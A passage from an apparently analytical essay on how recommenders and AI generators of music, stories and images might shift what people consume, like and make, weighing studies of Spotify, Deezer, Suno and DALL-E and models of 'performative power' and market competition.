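Schnidman estimated listeners' behaviour from a sample of 100,000 Spotify sessions in the summer of 2018, and potential revenue from the songs in the American top 200. The main prediction covers 749 songs released in the first nine months of that year. If Spotify had recommended songs at random, 248 of the 749 (33%) would have been unprofitable and so would not have been released, and listeners would have been about 2% less satisfied, by the model's measure. If it had recommended songs purely by popularity, about 60% would have been unprofitable and listeners would have been about 5% less satisfied.

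These predictions rest heavily on assumptions about costs. Schnidman could not observe what each song cost, so the model estimates it by subtracting a typical profit margin, between 16.5% and 24.4% depending on the label, from the song's expected revenue. The median estimated cost is $1.9 million. Because of this assumed margin, a typical song becomes unprofitable in the model if it loses about a fifth of its expected revenue. The random case also assumes that every song has a 25% chance of being recommended.

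The model's recommender is also partly an assumption. The session data show whether a song was recommended to the listener, but not which other songs Spotify considered. Schnidman instead uses whether people finished a song to estimate how the recommender chooses, because Spotify reportedly rewards songs that people finish. On this measure, making a song about 68 seconds longer cuts its odds of recommendation by about 17%. But people are more likely to finish a short song however the recommender works, and the song and listener features in the model explain very little of the variation.

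### Shorter songs and less variety?

Schnidman reports that songs would be eight seconds longer on average with random recommendations. Eight seconds is the gap between the songs that would still be profitable, which average 210 seconds, and those that would not, which average 202. The first group is only about 2.8 seconds longer on average than all 749 songs together. In the model, musicians cannot rewrite a song to suit the recommender, so the difference comes entirely from which existing songs get released.

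The evidence that musicians shortened their songs is correlational. The average song on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American singles chart, got about 12 seconds shorter after Spotify launched in America in 2011 and another 24 seconds shorter after it introduced recommendations in 2015. Schnidman rounds the total to 40 seconds. Other changes in those years could have contributed. In particular, Spotify pays for any play of more than 30 seconds, so two short songs can earn more than one long one even without a recommender.

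A change in listeners' preferences is another possible cause. Schnidman found that their preferences for song length hardly changed between 2017 and 2021 and, if anything, moved slightly towards longer songs. This is evidence against the explanation for those years, but preferences may still have changed around 2011 or 2015.

Schnidman also concludes that recommender systems have reduced variety in music, but the model's largest result suggests the opposite. With random recommendations, the songs that remain profitable average 140 beats per minute, while those that drop out average 94. Recommendations therefore keep many slower songs on the market. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, removing those songs would reduce the spread of tempos (the standard deviation) from about 30 beats per minute to 23. Recommendations could still make music more uniform, for example if musicians copy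 whatever gets recommended, but the model doesn't include such responses.

If the participants are the 749 songs and the outcome is whether a company releases each one, the model implies that $P$ is at most 0.33. The true figure may be lower because the model's costs can make a song unprofitable even under the existing recommender. Unlike the playlist figures, this is a prediction about a change Spotify never made.

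The effects are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared directly.

| Source | Population | Action | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Waldfogel | Followers of Today's Top Hits | Add one song | Daily plays of that song per follower | +0.014 |
| Aguiar and Waldfogel | Followers of ¡Viva Latino! | Add one song | Daily plays of that song per follower | +0.031 |
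| Aguiar and Waldfogel | Songs near rank 50 worldwide | Include in the Global Top 50 | Daily plays of the song | +4.7% |
| Aguiar and Waldfogel | New songs in 26 countries | Rank 1st instead of 50th on New Music Friday | Chance of reaching the national top 200 | Just under +50 points |
| Salganik and colleagues | Music Lab visitors | Show download counts | Downloads per person | +0.1 and −0.1 in the two experiments |
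| Schnidman | 749 charting songs from 2018 | Recommend at random | Song is unprofitable | 33% of songs (model prediction) |

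## What would have to be measured for a generator?

A streaming service arranges songs that already exist, so an investigator can list them and count how often people choose each one. Hardt and colleagues build the data point for their display design from the probability that a viewer picks each item on a fixed list. This doesn't work for a generator, because most of its songs don't exist until somebody asks for them. If the same listener could live through the same month twice, the two sets of songs would have almost nothing in common. The distance between the two lists of probabilities would be close to 2, the largest possible value, even if the company had not updated the generator either time.

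An investigator has to either describe generated songs by features they share, such as genre or tempo, or measure how people respond to works that stay the same. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same update to the generator.

### When consumption changes and taste does not

Suppose that when a request doesn't name a style, a music generator makes a ballad 80% of the time and a dance track 20% of the time, and an update reverses these shares. Two of three listeners never name a style and play whatever they get. The third always asks for as many ballads as dance tracks. All three also rate the same set of ballads and dance tracks by human musicians.

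| Listener | Dance share, old default | Dance share, new default | Distance | Ratings (ballads, dance), old default | Ratings (ballads, dance), new default | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | | | 0 |

If this update is the only action in the set, $P$ is 0.40 for consumption and zero for taste. Listener 1 now plays mostly dance music but still prefers ballads. If the generated songs are as good as the human ones, the average rating of the songs this listener hears falls from 7.6 to 6.4.

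Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts with asking people directly. *Musical preferences of Brazilian high school students*, for example, infers the structure of students' preferences from how often they listen to 33 styles. This kind of inference is safe only if the options stay the same. Measuring the generator's effect by listening frequency would show a large change in taste for two of the three listeners.

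Taste can also change without any change in the logs. Months of generated ballads might make a listener tired of ballads, but the logs won't show it if the generator keeps making them and the listener keeps playing them.

### Measuring taste with reference works

Taste here means how a person responds to a fixed set of reference works, none of them made by the generator under test. The company cannot change these works, even when it changes what it offers.

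Even before generators, psychologists had a reason to test people's preferences with actual music instead of genre names. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* points out that "jazz" covers both Louis Armstrong and John Coltrane, so two people who say they like jazz may like different things. It cites work by Rentfrow, Goldberg and Levitin, who asked people to react to pieces of music from many genres. Generators make genre names even less reliable, because after a year of generated "jazz" a listener may use the word for a different sound while still responding to Coltrane as before.

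Having people rate a reference song before and after an update could itself change the rating, because people can come to like a song more or less simply by hearing it repeatedly. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) studies it in data from a streaming service. Comparing people who got the update with people who did not should remove most of this effect, as long as both groups hear the song equally often.

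The measurement would also have to account for beliefs about who made a work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human and named a favourite. For every picture, liking it was correlated with believing that a human had made it. The data cannot show which causes which. But if using an image generator makes people suspect that any picture might be AI-made, they may rate unlabelled pictures lower even if their visual taste has not changed. Showing all participants the maker of each reference work would reduce this problem.

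The investigator also has to decide what counts as a change in ratings. Suppose listener 1 becomes a harsher judge and gives ballads 7 and dance tracks 5 instead of 8 and 6. Both ratings have fallen by a point, but the preference for ballads is still two points. An investigator interested in relative taste should use the gap between the two ratings as the data point.

Random variation is a less obvious source of error. Suppose a listener rates a song 6 or 8 with equal probability, depending on mood, whatever the company does. Two independent ratings will differ by two points half the time, so the expected distance between them is one point even though the update has no effect. To avoid this, the data point should be the listener's expected rating, which is 7 with or without the update.

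Even a careful measure of taste is indirect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) models preferences as a hidden cause of behaviour and acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check them against.

### Population and actions

The obvious population to measure is listeners. A second is the many people who use generators to make things, since they may change how they work. A third is human artists, including those who have never used a generator. An artist who gives up produces no new works to measure, so the data point for each artist has to include giving up as a possible outcome.

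The investigator should fix the membership of any chosen population before the action. Otherwise, an update that drives away everyone who dislikes it could seem to have no effect, because only those who remain would be measured.

The action set could include any of these changes:

- **A new model** may change many features at once, so a large effect does not show which feature caused it.
- **A new default style** directly affects only requests that leave the style open.
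- **Personalisation** gives different people different defaults. It cannot lower $P$ when added to the set, because the company could still give everyone the same default.
- **A house aesthetic** is a look or sound that appears in almost everything the generator makes, even when users ask for something else.

A company can make some of these changes without a new model by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions it adds to what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed these instructions to make GPT-4o flatter users less. A company could introduce a house aesthetic the same way, perhaps within hours, so an action set limited to new models would leave out some of the easiest changes.

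### Which outcome?

Plays are easy to count, but they measure consumption rather than taste. One refinement is to count only plays of music that people looked for themselves, which Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) separate from plays that follow a recommendation on Spotify. These plays are probably closer to taste, although people can only look for music they know about.

Willingness to pay reflects how strongly people want something, but it also depends on the alternatives. A listener who would have paid a dollar for a ballad may offer 50 cents once a generator makes similar ones for free, while still rating the ballad 8 out of 10. For human artists, the outcome to measure could be a feature of their new works, such as tempo or colour.

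Which action appears to have the larger effect can also depend on the outcome measured. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave people who rarely listened to electronic music a short mix of it every weekday for four weeks. One group heard a different genre each day and the other heard only trance. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks. The varied group opened more playlists (a median of 15 per session, against 9). The trance group seemed to like its music slightly more, but the evidence for that difference is weak. An investigator would conclude that variety had the larger positive effect by counting playlists, but might conclude the opposite by using ratings.

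### Two distances can rank the same updates differently

Suppose every listener currently plays only ballads, at 70 beats per minute. The company could release update A, which moves 40% of playing time to pop at 100 beats per minute, or update B, which moves 30% to dance music at 130.

| | Ballads | Pop | Dance | Playing time that changes genre | Average change in tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
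| Now | 100% | 0% | 0% | | |
| Update A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 12 beats per minute |
| Update B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 18 beats per minute |

If the distance is the share of playing time that changes genre, update A has the larger effect and $P$ is 40% of playing time. If the distance is the earth mover's distance in tempo, which also counts how far playing time moves, update B has the larger effect and $P$ is 18 beats per minute.

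Both distances are reasonable. Share of playing time is suitable for studying which musicians lose their audience, because ballad singers lose the same share whether listeners move to pop or dance. Tempo is suitable for studying how different the music sounds. For creators, Hardt and colleagues suggest basing the distance on how hard it is for them to change their work. A singer can speed up a song in an afternoon, but learning to produce dance music might take a year.

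### Does the change last?

If listeners go back to ballads as soon as the old default returns, they were probably just playing what they were offered. A difference that remains after exposure stops is evidence that the listeners themselves have changed. A complete specification therefore needs to state how long the action lasts and when the measurement takes place.

There is limited evidence that even ordinary recommendations have lasting effects on taste. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the research on how they shape preferences as mixed and inconclusive. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed over 300 Spotify users who had each chosen a genre to explore, and randomly gave them a first playlist either close to their existing preferences or typical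 of the genre. The first playlist affected the settings people chose in the second session, but the effect faded in later ones.

Over the six weeks, participants' most-played tracks also moved somewhat towards their chosen genre. This is weak evidence that their tastes changed, because play counts measure consumption and people who choose a genre to explore may already be moving towards it.

Porcaro and colleagues measured attitudes again four weeks after the participants' last session. The share of people who were fairly open to electronic music, meaning willing to hear an hour of it at least once a week, had risen from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. The study had no control group, so the rises could have other causes. The gap between the two increases is only two or three people. The researchers also asked about electronic music as a label, so they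 did not measure taste with reference works.

The experiment on X's feed algorithm is much larger, with 4,965 people completing it, but its evidence of persistence is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues built an index from participants' views on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index, while switching it off had no measurable effect. If opinions depended only on the feed people were currently using, the two switches should have had effects of similar size in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that the algorithm's influence persists after people stop using it.

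However, nobody in the experiment was switched to the algorithm and then back again, so the design cannot support the claim in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) that the effects persist even after users return to the chronological feed. The people who started on the algorithmic feed may also have differed from those who started on the chronological one. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences could explain part of it.

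The algorithm also had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed. About 12% of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher. People would keep seeing these posts after the algorithm was turned off, so a lasting difference in opinion might depend on continued exposure.

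A generator could leave similar traces in saved songs, reused prompts and a stored profile of what the listener liked. An investigator studying consumption should leave these traces in place, because they are part of the company's effect. To study taste, it would be better to remove them for a few weeks and then ask listeners to rate the reference works.

### Who caused the change?

A generated song may depend on the company that developed the model, the user who wrote the prompt and the service that distributed the result. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the company's influence from the user's for images. The study asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts, and randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E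 3 with hidden rewriting of their prompts.

People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting got slightly closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2. The gain was 0.0164 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the model contributed, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Similarity rose by 0.0084, so they credit 51% of the gain to the model and the rest to better prompts.

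The split of the gain between prompts and model depends on which change is counted first. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2, similarity was only 0.0020 higher than with the original prompts, which could easily be chance. Counting the prompts first would credit them with about 12% of the gain and the model with 88%. The longer prompts helped mainly because the new model could use the extra detail.

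Measuring performative power does not require this split. People wrote different prompts because they had a different model, so the whole gain is an effect of the upgrade. Jahani and colleagues do not calculate $P$. But if each person's data point is the expected similarity of their images to the target, the result implies $P \geq 0.0164$ for these participants and any action set that includes the upgrade.

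Prompts are not entirely the user's contribution either. DALL-E 3's programming interface normally passed each prompt to GPT-4, a language model, which rewrote it, often adding details or changing the meaning. Participants didn't know this might be happening. With the rewriting left on, the gain over DALL-E 2 fell by 58%. The rewriting might have helped people who wanted an attractive picture, but here it made a particular picture harder to copy.

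The share of variation attributed to the model or the prompt also depends on which outcome is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 language models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality and the choice of model 41%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 51%. These shares would change with a different selection of models or prompts. For example, none of the prompts was designed to change the number of ideas, and one that asked for exactly five would probably have had a large effect on it.

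When one company develops a generator and another distributes its output, their separate effects may not add up to the total. Suppose someone plays generated dance tracks ten times a week, but only because one company's model makes them and another company's streaming service recommends them. Either company could reduce the ten plays to zero on its own, so each has an effect of ten plays, and the two effects sum to twenty even though there are only ten plays in total. To measure the developer's power separately, an investigator could keep the service's recommendation rule fixed while the model changes.

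In some systems, even the artist does not know exactly what the listener heard. *MultiVerse* (2026) deals with songs whose lyrics the system generates at the moment of listening, so the songwriter cannot check every version in advance. An investigator would have to record the version each person received.

### Three complete specifications

The specifications below are hypothetical. The music specification covers taste, the fiction one covers consumption, and the image one covers new works made by humans. All the data points are expected values, so that random variation does not count as an effect.

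| Choice | Music | Fiction | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who used the generator in the previous month | Everyone who subscribed to a story app on a set date, including those who later leave | Illustrators who posted work in the previous year, whether or not they use the generator |
| Action set | Make any one of five styles the default for 12 weeks, then restore the old default | For eight weeks, choose happy or sad endings for each reader when a request leaves the ending open | Replace the model for a year with any of three candidates whose house aesthetics are glossy, flat and grainy |
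| Data point | Average rating out of ten for the reference songs in each of the five styles | Share of all reading time, inside and outside the app, spent on stories with sad endings | Shares of the year's months in which the illustrator's new works, made without AI, are mostly glossy, flat, grainy, something else or absent |
| Distance | Average absolute difference across the five styles | Absolute difference | Half the sum of the absolute differences |
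| Time of measurement | Four weeks after the old default returns | The last week of the new endings | The whole year |
| Kept fixed | The service's recommendation rule | The app's price and recommendation rule | The ranking rules of the sites where people see the images |

In the music case, $P = 0.5$ would mean that the most effective default changes listeners' ratings by half a point on average across the five styles, and that the difference remains a month after the default is removed. For fiction, $P = 0.10$ would mean that the company can shift the share of their time that readers spend on sad stories by ten percentage points on average. This value would not show whether readers had come to like sad stories more or less.

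For images, $P = 0.10$ would mean that the most effective new model changes how 10% of the average illustrator's year, or about 1.2 months, is classified. The illustrator might change style or produce no new work during that time. Of the three media, images would be the hardest to estimate $P$ for, because illustrators influence one another and a new model normally reaches all of them at once.

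## Does a large market share give a generator large power?

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for more than half of all new deliveries on peak days, but only 1 to 3% of streams. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts.

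Generators can supply half of all new music and still reach few listeners. Performative power measures how much a generator can change people, so its share of listening by real people matters more than its share of uploads. But even a large share of listening does not guarantee large power, because listeners may leave as soon as the generator's music changes.

### How much AI music do people hear?

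If the 85% fraud rate applies to all AI streams on Deezer, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Fraud across the whole catalogue was 8% in 2025, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). With those fraudulent streams also removed from the total, AI music accounts for roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine listening. The true share could be higher, because this calculation applies 2025 fraud rates to 2026 streams, and "up to 85%" suggests the rate was sometimes lower.

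Deezer attributes the low share of streams to its policy of keeping every AI track it detects out of recommendations and editors' playlists. That can't be the whole explanation, because uploads include only new tracks while streams cover the entire catalogue, so new songs by humans also have to compete with decades of older music. Apple Music has a similar gap. The blog post *AI Music Now Half of All Streaming Uploads* (giacomo.mov, 2026) cites an Apple executive who said that over a third of the tracks delivered to the service are fully AI-generated but get less than 0.5% of listening.

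Nevertheless, Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. AI music could still be a tiny share of their listening. If 0.3% of all saved tracks were AI-generated and these were spread at random, a person with $n$ saved tracks would have at least one with probability $1 - 0.997^n$, which reaches 57% at about 280 tracks. The new users had come from other streaming services and may not be typical listeners.

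Stream counts don't measure attention either. A playlist left on all night while someone sleeps gets more streams than an album someone sits down to hear.

The share of listening does limit one kind of power. Suppose distance is measured as the share of playing time that changes genre, and AI tracks take up 0.5% of the average listener's playing time. If the companies behind those tracks change the genre of every one, and people go on playing everything else as before, the average distance is at most 0.005 for all the generators together.

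This ceiling does not hold if the change leads people to play more AI music or different human music. It also leaves out songs people play in a generator's own app, which do not appear in Deezer's data.

### How large is Suno?

The music generator Suno had 2 million paying subscribers in February 2026. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said then that over 100 million people had used it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. A data breach later provided a rough outside check, because the stolen dataset contained more than 55 million unique email addresses (Varvaris, 2026, *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*). That supports a user base in the tens of millions, but neither number measures how many people still use Suno or how often.

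Among people who release AI music, Suno seems to have few serious rivals. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,743 tracks in which 92.8% came from Suno. If that were its share of the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would exceed 8,600. However, the tracks were not a random sample, because artists had submitted them to a chart of AI songs run by SIQA (2026), which published the analysis. SIQA also found meaningful human creative work in 86% of the submissions, so they are a different group from the fully AI-generated songs that Deezer counts.

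In the first quarter of 2026, Suno made up 90.4% of submissions to the same chart, according to the blog AI Musicpreneur. BandLab came second with 3.6%, and ElevenLabs and Udio each had less than 1%. The two results are consistent, but both have the same bias.

Most generated songs probably never reach a streaming service. Unchained Music's *Suno Hits $300 Million in Revenue and 2 Million Subscribers* cites unnamed "industry estimates" that Suno produces about 7 million tracks a day. If that is right, at most one in 78 Suno tracks reaches Deezer.

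Suno may not know its share of listening, because it does not track songs after users export them. Partly for this reason, the record companies Universal and Sony, which are suing Suno, have asked a court to make the distributor DistroKid disclose how many of the tracks it handles are AI-generated and how much those tracks earn. Deezer could help measure that share, since its software can usually identify which generator made a track. Counting genuine plays of each generator's tracks would give a much more useful market share than counting submissions to a chart.

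Measuring market share in fiction and images would require units other than streams. For fiction, the closest equivalent is reading time. A generator may take minutes to write a novel that takes ten hours to read, so the gap between its share of new titles and its share of reading could be even wider than in music. For images, people often see an illustration beside an article they came to read, so a generator can reach viewers who never chose its work. Counting views would therefore exaggerate how much attention the images get, but counting only the images people save would miss most of the audience.

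### Dividing a monopolist's power

Hardt and colleagues analyse a simple market called a mixture economy, in which $C$ firms offer the same kind of service and each participant picks one at random with equal chances. When one firm changes its system, each participant has a $1/C$ chance of being its customer and responding as they would to a monopolist. Otherwise, their behaviour doesn't change. One firm's power is therefore at most $1/C$ of a monopolist's. If a monopolist could move listeners by 0.20 on average, each of five equal generators could move them by no more than 0.04.

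By the same reasoning, a generator with a share $s$ of listeners has $s$ times the monopolist's power if its listeners respond like everyone else. With 60% of listeners, its power would be 0.12.

In practice, the people who choose one generator may be easier to influence than those who choose another, so a generator's power is its share of listeners multiplied by the average change among those listeners. In the invented market below, each company makes the same change to its generator.

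| Generator | Share of listeners | Average change among its own listeners | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 20% | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| All three under one owner | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Generator A has three times as many listeners as B but less than a third of B's power. Perhaps A's customers are musicians who specify every detail in their prompts, while B's customers listen to whatever it generates.

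The mixture economy also assumes that each person uses only one generator and does not switch when it changes. If people divide their time among several generators, $s$ can stand for a share of playing time instead of a share of people. But if people switch when a generator changes, the result can be completely different.

### How good is the alternative?

How far people will go along with a change depends on what else they could do. Hardt and colleagues study this in a model of strategic classification, in which people change something about themselves or their work to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. For a single firm, the model gives an upper limit on power:

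$$P \leq 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

A favourable decision is worth $\gamma$ to each participant. $\Delta\gamma$ is how much more this is than the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is better. $L$ is the greatest distance a participant can move per unit of cost.

Suppose a songwriter uses a generator to turn sketches into finished recordings, but the generator makes usable recordings only at certain tempos. A recording at the tempo the songwriter had in mind would be worth $12 to them, and the best alternative is worth $8, so $\Delta\gamma$ is $4. Each beat per minute away from that tempo lowers the recording's value by $0.20, so $L$ is 5 beats per minute per dollar. The songwriter will therefore accept a shift of up to 20 beats per minute.

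The formula includes a factor of 2 because people may have already adapted to the generator. If the songwriter had 100 beats per minute in mind but the generator currently requires 80, the song has already moved by 20. An update that requires 120 would move it by 40, which is the limit, $2 \times 5 \times 4$. If a rival tool improves until it is worth $11, the limit falls to 10 beats per minute, and at $12 it falls to zero.

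The model fits this songwriter fairly well, because someone with a particular song in mind can tell how far a recording is from it. It works less well for a person who just wants background music. That listener hardly minds moving from guitar to piano, so $L$ is very large, and under the formula a generator only slightly better than its rivals could have a great deal of power.

The model also measures changes from a fixed starting point, but people's taste may move. After a year of songs at 120 beats per minute, the songwriter may come to find 120 natural and accept anything up to 140. A series of updates could then move the songwriter much further than any single update could.

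The alternatives can change too, sometimes because of the generator. If cheap generated recordings drive session musicians out of business, the songwriter's best alternative gets worse and $\Delta\gamma$ rises. A company can also withdraw one of its own alternatives. For example, Suno announced that it would retire its older models, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026).

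### Two competitors can be enough

Under strong assumptions, competition can remove a firm's power however valuable its service is. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that each set a threshold participants must reach to be accepted. A firm earns money from each suitable participant it accepts and loses the same amount on each unsuitable one. Participants always choose the firm that offers them the better deal. In equilibrium, the firms set the same threshold and neither makes a profit.

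If one firm then raises its threshold, all its participants go to the other firm and behave exactly as before. If it lowers its threshold, it attracts everyone, including so many unsuitable participants that it makes a loss. The model excludes loss-making actions, and none of the remaining actions changes what anyone does, so both firms have $P = 0$. The result resembles Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling identical goods undercut each other until the price equals cost.

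Each firm in this model has half the market but no power, because participants switch between firms. In a mixture economy with two firms, participants do not switch, and each firm can have up to half of a monopolist's power with the same market share. Hardt and colleagues therefore argue that market share is a good proxy for power only when customers are slow to switch.

Most real markets probably lie between these extremes. If a fraction $q$ of a generator's users would switch to an unchanged rival and keep their old habits, and the rest would change by $m$ on average, the effect on the whole population is

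$$s(1-q)m.$$

Take $m = 0.20$. A generator with 90% of the market that loses 95% of its users over an unwelcome update has an effect of $0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.009$. A generator with 5% of the market whose users all stay has an effect of $0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.010$.

Users of art generators are less likely to switch than the two-firm model assumes. Music generators differ in sound, so a second one may not offer the voice or style a person likes in the first. Users also build up saved songs and prompts that work well with one system. Above all, people can't leave because of a change they haven't noticed. Many would notice if guitar pop gave way to piano overnight, but fewer would notice if pictures became slightly glossier each month.

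Excluding loss-making actions is also doubtful for companies with rich investors. Suno raised $250 million in November 2025, according to Unchained Music. A company with that much money could run a generous free service at a loss, draw users away from its rivals and change what those users make. An investigator who thinks this is realistic should include it in the action set. The proof that power is zero then no longer applies.

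### Why personalisation raises power

A single rule for everyone cannot shift each person as far as that person would go. Suppose three songwriters have 80, 100 and 120 beats per minute in mind, have not yet adapted to any generator, and will each accept a shift of up to 20. If the company makes recordings usable only at 100 beats per minute, the first and third songwriters move by 20 and the second does not move, for an average shift of 13.3. No single rule shifts them more on average. If the company can set a different rule for each songwriter, it can move all three by 20.

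Hardt and colleagues prove the general version of this result. With full personalisation, a firm can accept from each person only the most distant option that person would still go along with. Its power is then the average of these distances, which is the most any set of rules can give it. The increase does not depend on the firm's market share.

Generators are well suited to personalisation because they make a new work for each request and may store what a person has asked for, skipped or saved. But the result assumes that the action set contains the ideal rule for each person, and finding that rule would require knowing how much change each person will accept. If the company guesses 25 beats per minute for a songwriter who will accept only 20, the songwriter leaves and the song does not change. Including every possible personalised rule therefore gives a figure for what the company could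 do with perfect knowledge, which may be far more than it could do in practice.

### Reach is not enough

In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen (2025) uses the same term for the capacity of a scientific model or prediction to change what it describes. In this account, performative power depends on reach (how many people encounter the prediction, and which people), acceptance (whether they believe it and act on it) and relevance (whether it matters to them and to what they do).

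High reach and acceptance have no effect without relevance. Van Basshuysen gives the example of a forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar in value. If it reaches mainly people who would never buy cryptocurrency, it has no effect on the price, even if they all believe it.

These ideas need some adjustment for art, because a song doesn't usually make a prediction that people can believe. Acceptance could instead mean willingness to play the song and keep it. By that definition, acceptance of AI music is mixed. In the 2026 survey that Wendel reports, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, but 41% wanted to filter it out of their service. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell over about six months. About a third of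 respondents were indifferent.

These attitudes affect listening only when people know what they are hearing. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Among new Deezer subscribers, 57% did have some, but they are a different group, so this figure doesn't show how many of the 74% were wrong. An earlier survey suggests that many were. When people heard two AI songs and one human song, 97% couldn't tell them apart, according to Deezer. Labels are not always reliable either. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that suppliers had labelled about a third of AI-generated or AI-assisted releases as human-made. People who say they reject AI music may therefore accept it without knowing.

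Whether a large market share gives a generator large power depends on the outcome the investigator chooses to measure. A generator of quiet music for sleeping could reach millions of people who play it every night. It would have a large effect on their total listening time, but perhaps none on how they rate ballads. Suppose a generator reaches 60% of listeners, half of those keep playing its songs, and a tenth of that half rate ballads differently as a result. The generator has then changed how only 3% of all listeners rate ballads.

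Van Basshuysen measures power against what would have happened without the prediction. By that standard, a generator that has already persuaded everyone to play piano music is powerful, even if its $P$ is zero because nothing it does now would change their habits.

### When generators change together

Competition limits a firm's power only if some competitors leave their products unchanged. Hardt and colleagues write that when firms in the mixture economy collude, their powers add up to that of a monopolist, and mention common ownership as one possible reason for collusion. If several companies adapt the same general model, called a base model, for their own generators, the effect could be similar without any agreement between them.

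Suppose five story apps each have 20% of readers and all run on the same language model. If one app starts writing sad endings, half of its readers switch to another app and keep their old habits. The rest move 20% of their reading time to sad stories. The average effect over all readers is $0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.02$. If the supplier of the base model makes the same change, it affects all five apps, so readers can't avoid it by switching between them. If readers stay with the apps, the average effect is 0.20.

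This joint effect is twice the sum of the five separate effects, which is 0.10. If every reader would leave an app that changed on its own, the separate effects would all be zero, but the joint effect would still be 0.20. An investigator who tests the apps one at a time and adds up the results could therefore miss most of the power. The supplier of the base model needs a separate assessment, even if it has no story app and so no share of that market.

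Readers could still turn to books by humans, and this outside option limits the five apps' joint power. But those books now have to be a good alternative to all five apps, and human authors may not write a new story on request or for the same price.

A shared style is harder to assess when nobody controls it. Five companies with separate models might all come to produce the same glossy pictures because they train on similar images or copy one another's successes. Viewers would have few alternatives, yet no single company could change all five generators. The investigator would have to assess the companies as if they acted together, and the result would not show that they are likely to do so.

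van Basshuysen describes a related problem in science, where many similar predictions can have great influence together even if none does alone. They need not be identical, because similar predictions reinforce one another. Van Basshuysen calls this a "tyranny of the majority" when the predictions are also epistemically deficient, meaning that they spread inaccurate or biased beliefs. That last condition has no obvious equivalent for a style of music or illustration. Five generators with the same glossy style may have a large joint influence on what people look at, but an objection to that influence would have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as the loss of variety.

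## Have generators already changed what people make and like?

Generators have changed what people write and say, at least for short periods. Randomised experiments show this for very short stories and for individual words. The evidence on images comes mostly from artists who chose to use a generator, so it is harder to tell what the generator caused. There seems to be no comparable study of musicians.

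Researchers know much less about audiences. They have often asked whether people like AI-generated works, but nobody seems to have measured how people respond to a fixed set of human-made works before and after a period of exposure to AI songs, stories or images.

### Stories written with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned writers to be offered no story ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

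Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness included whether the story could become a published book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored poorly on an earlier word test of creativity gained most, and those who had scored well gained little.

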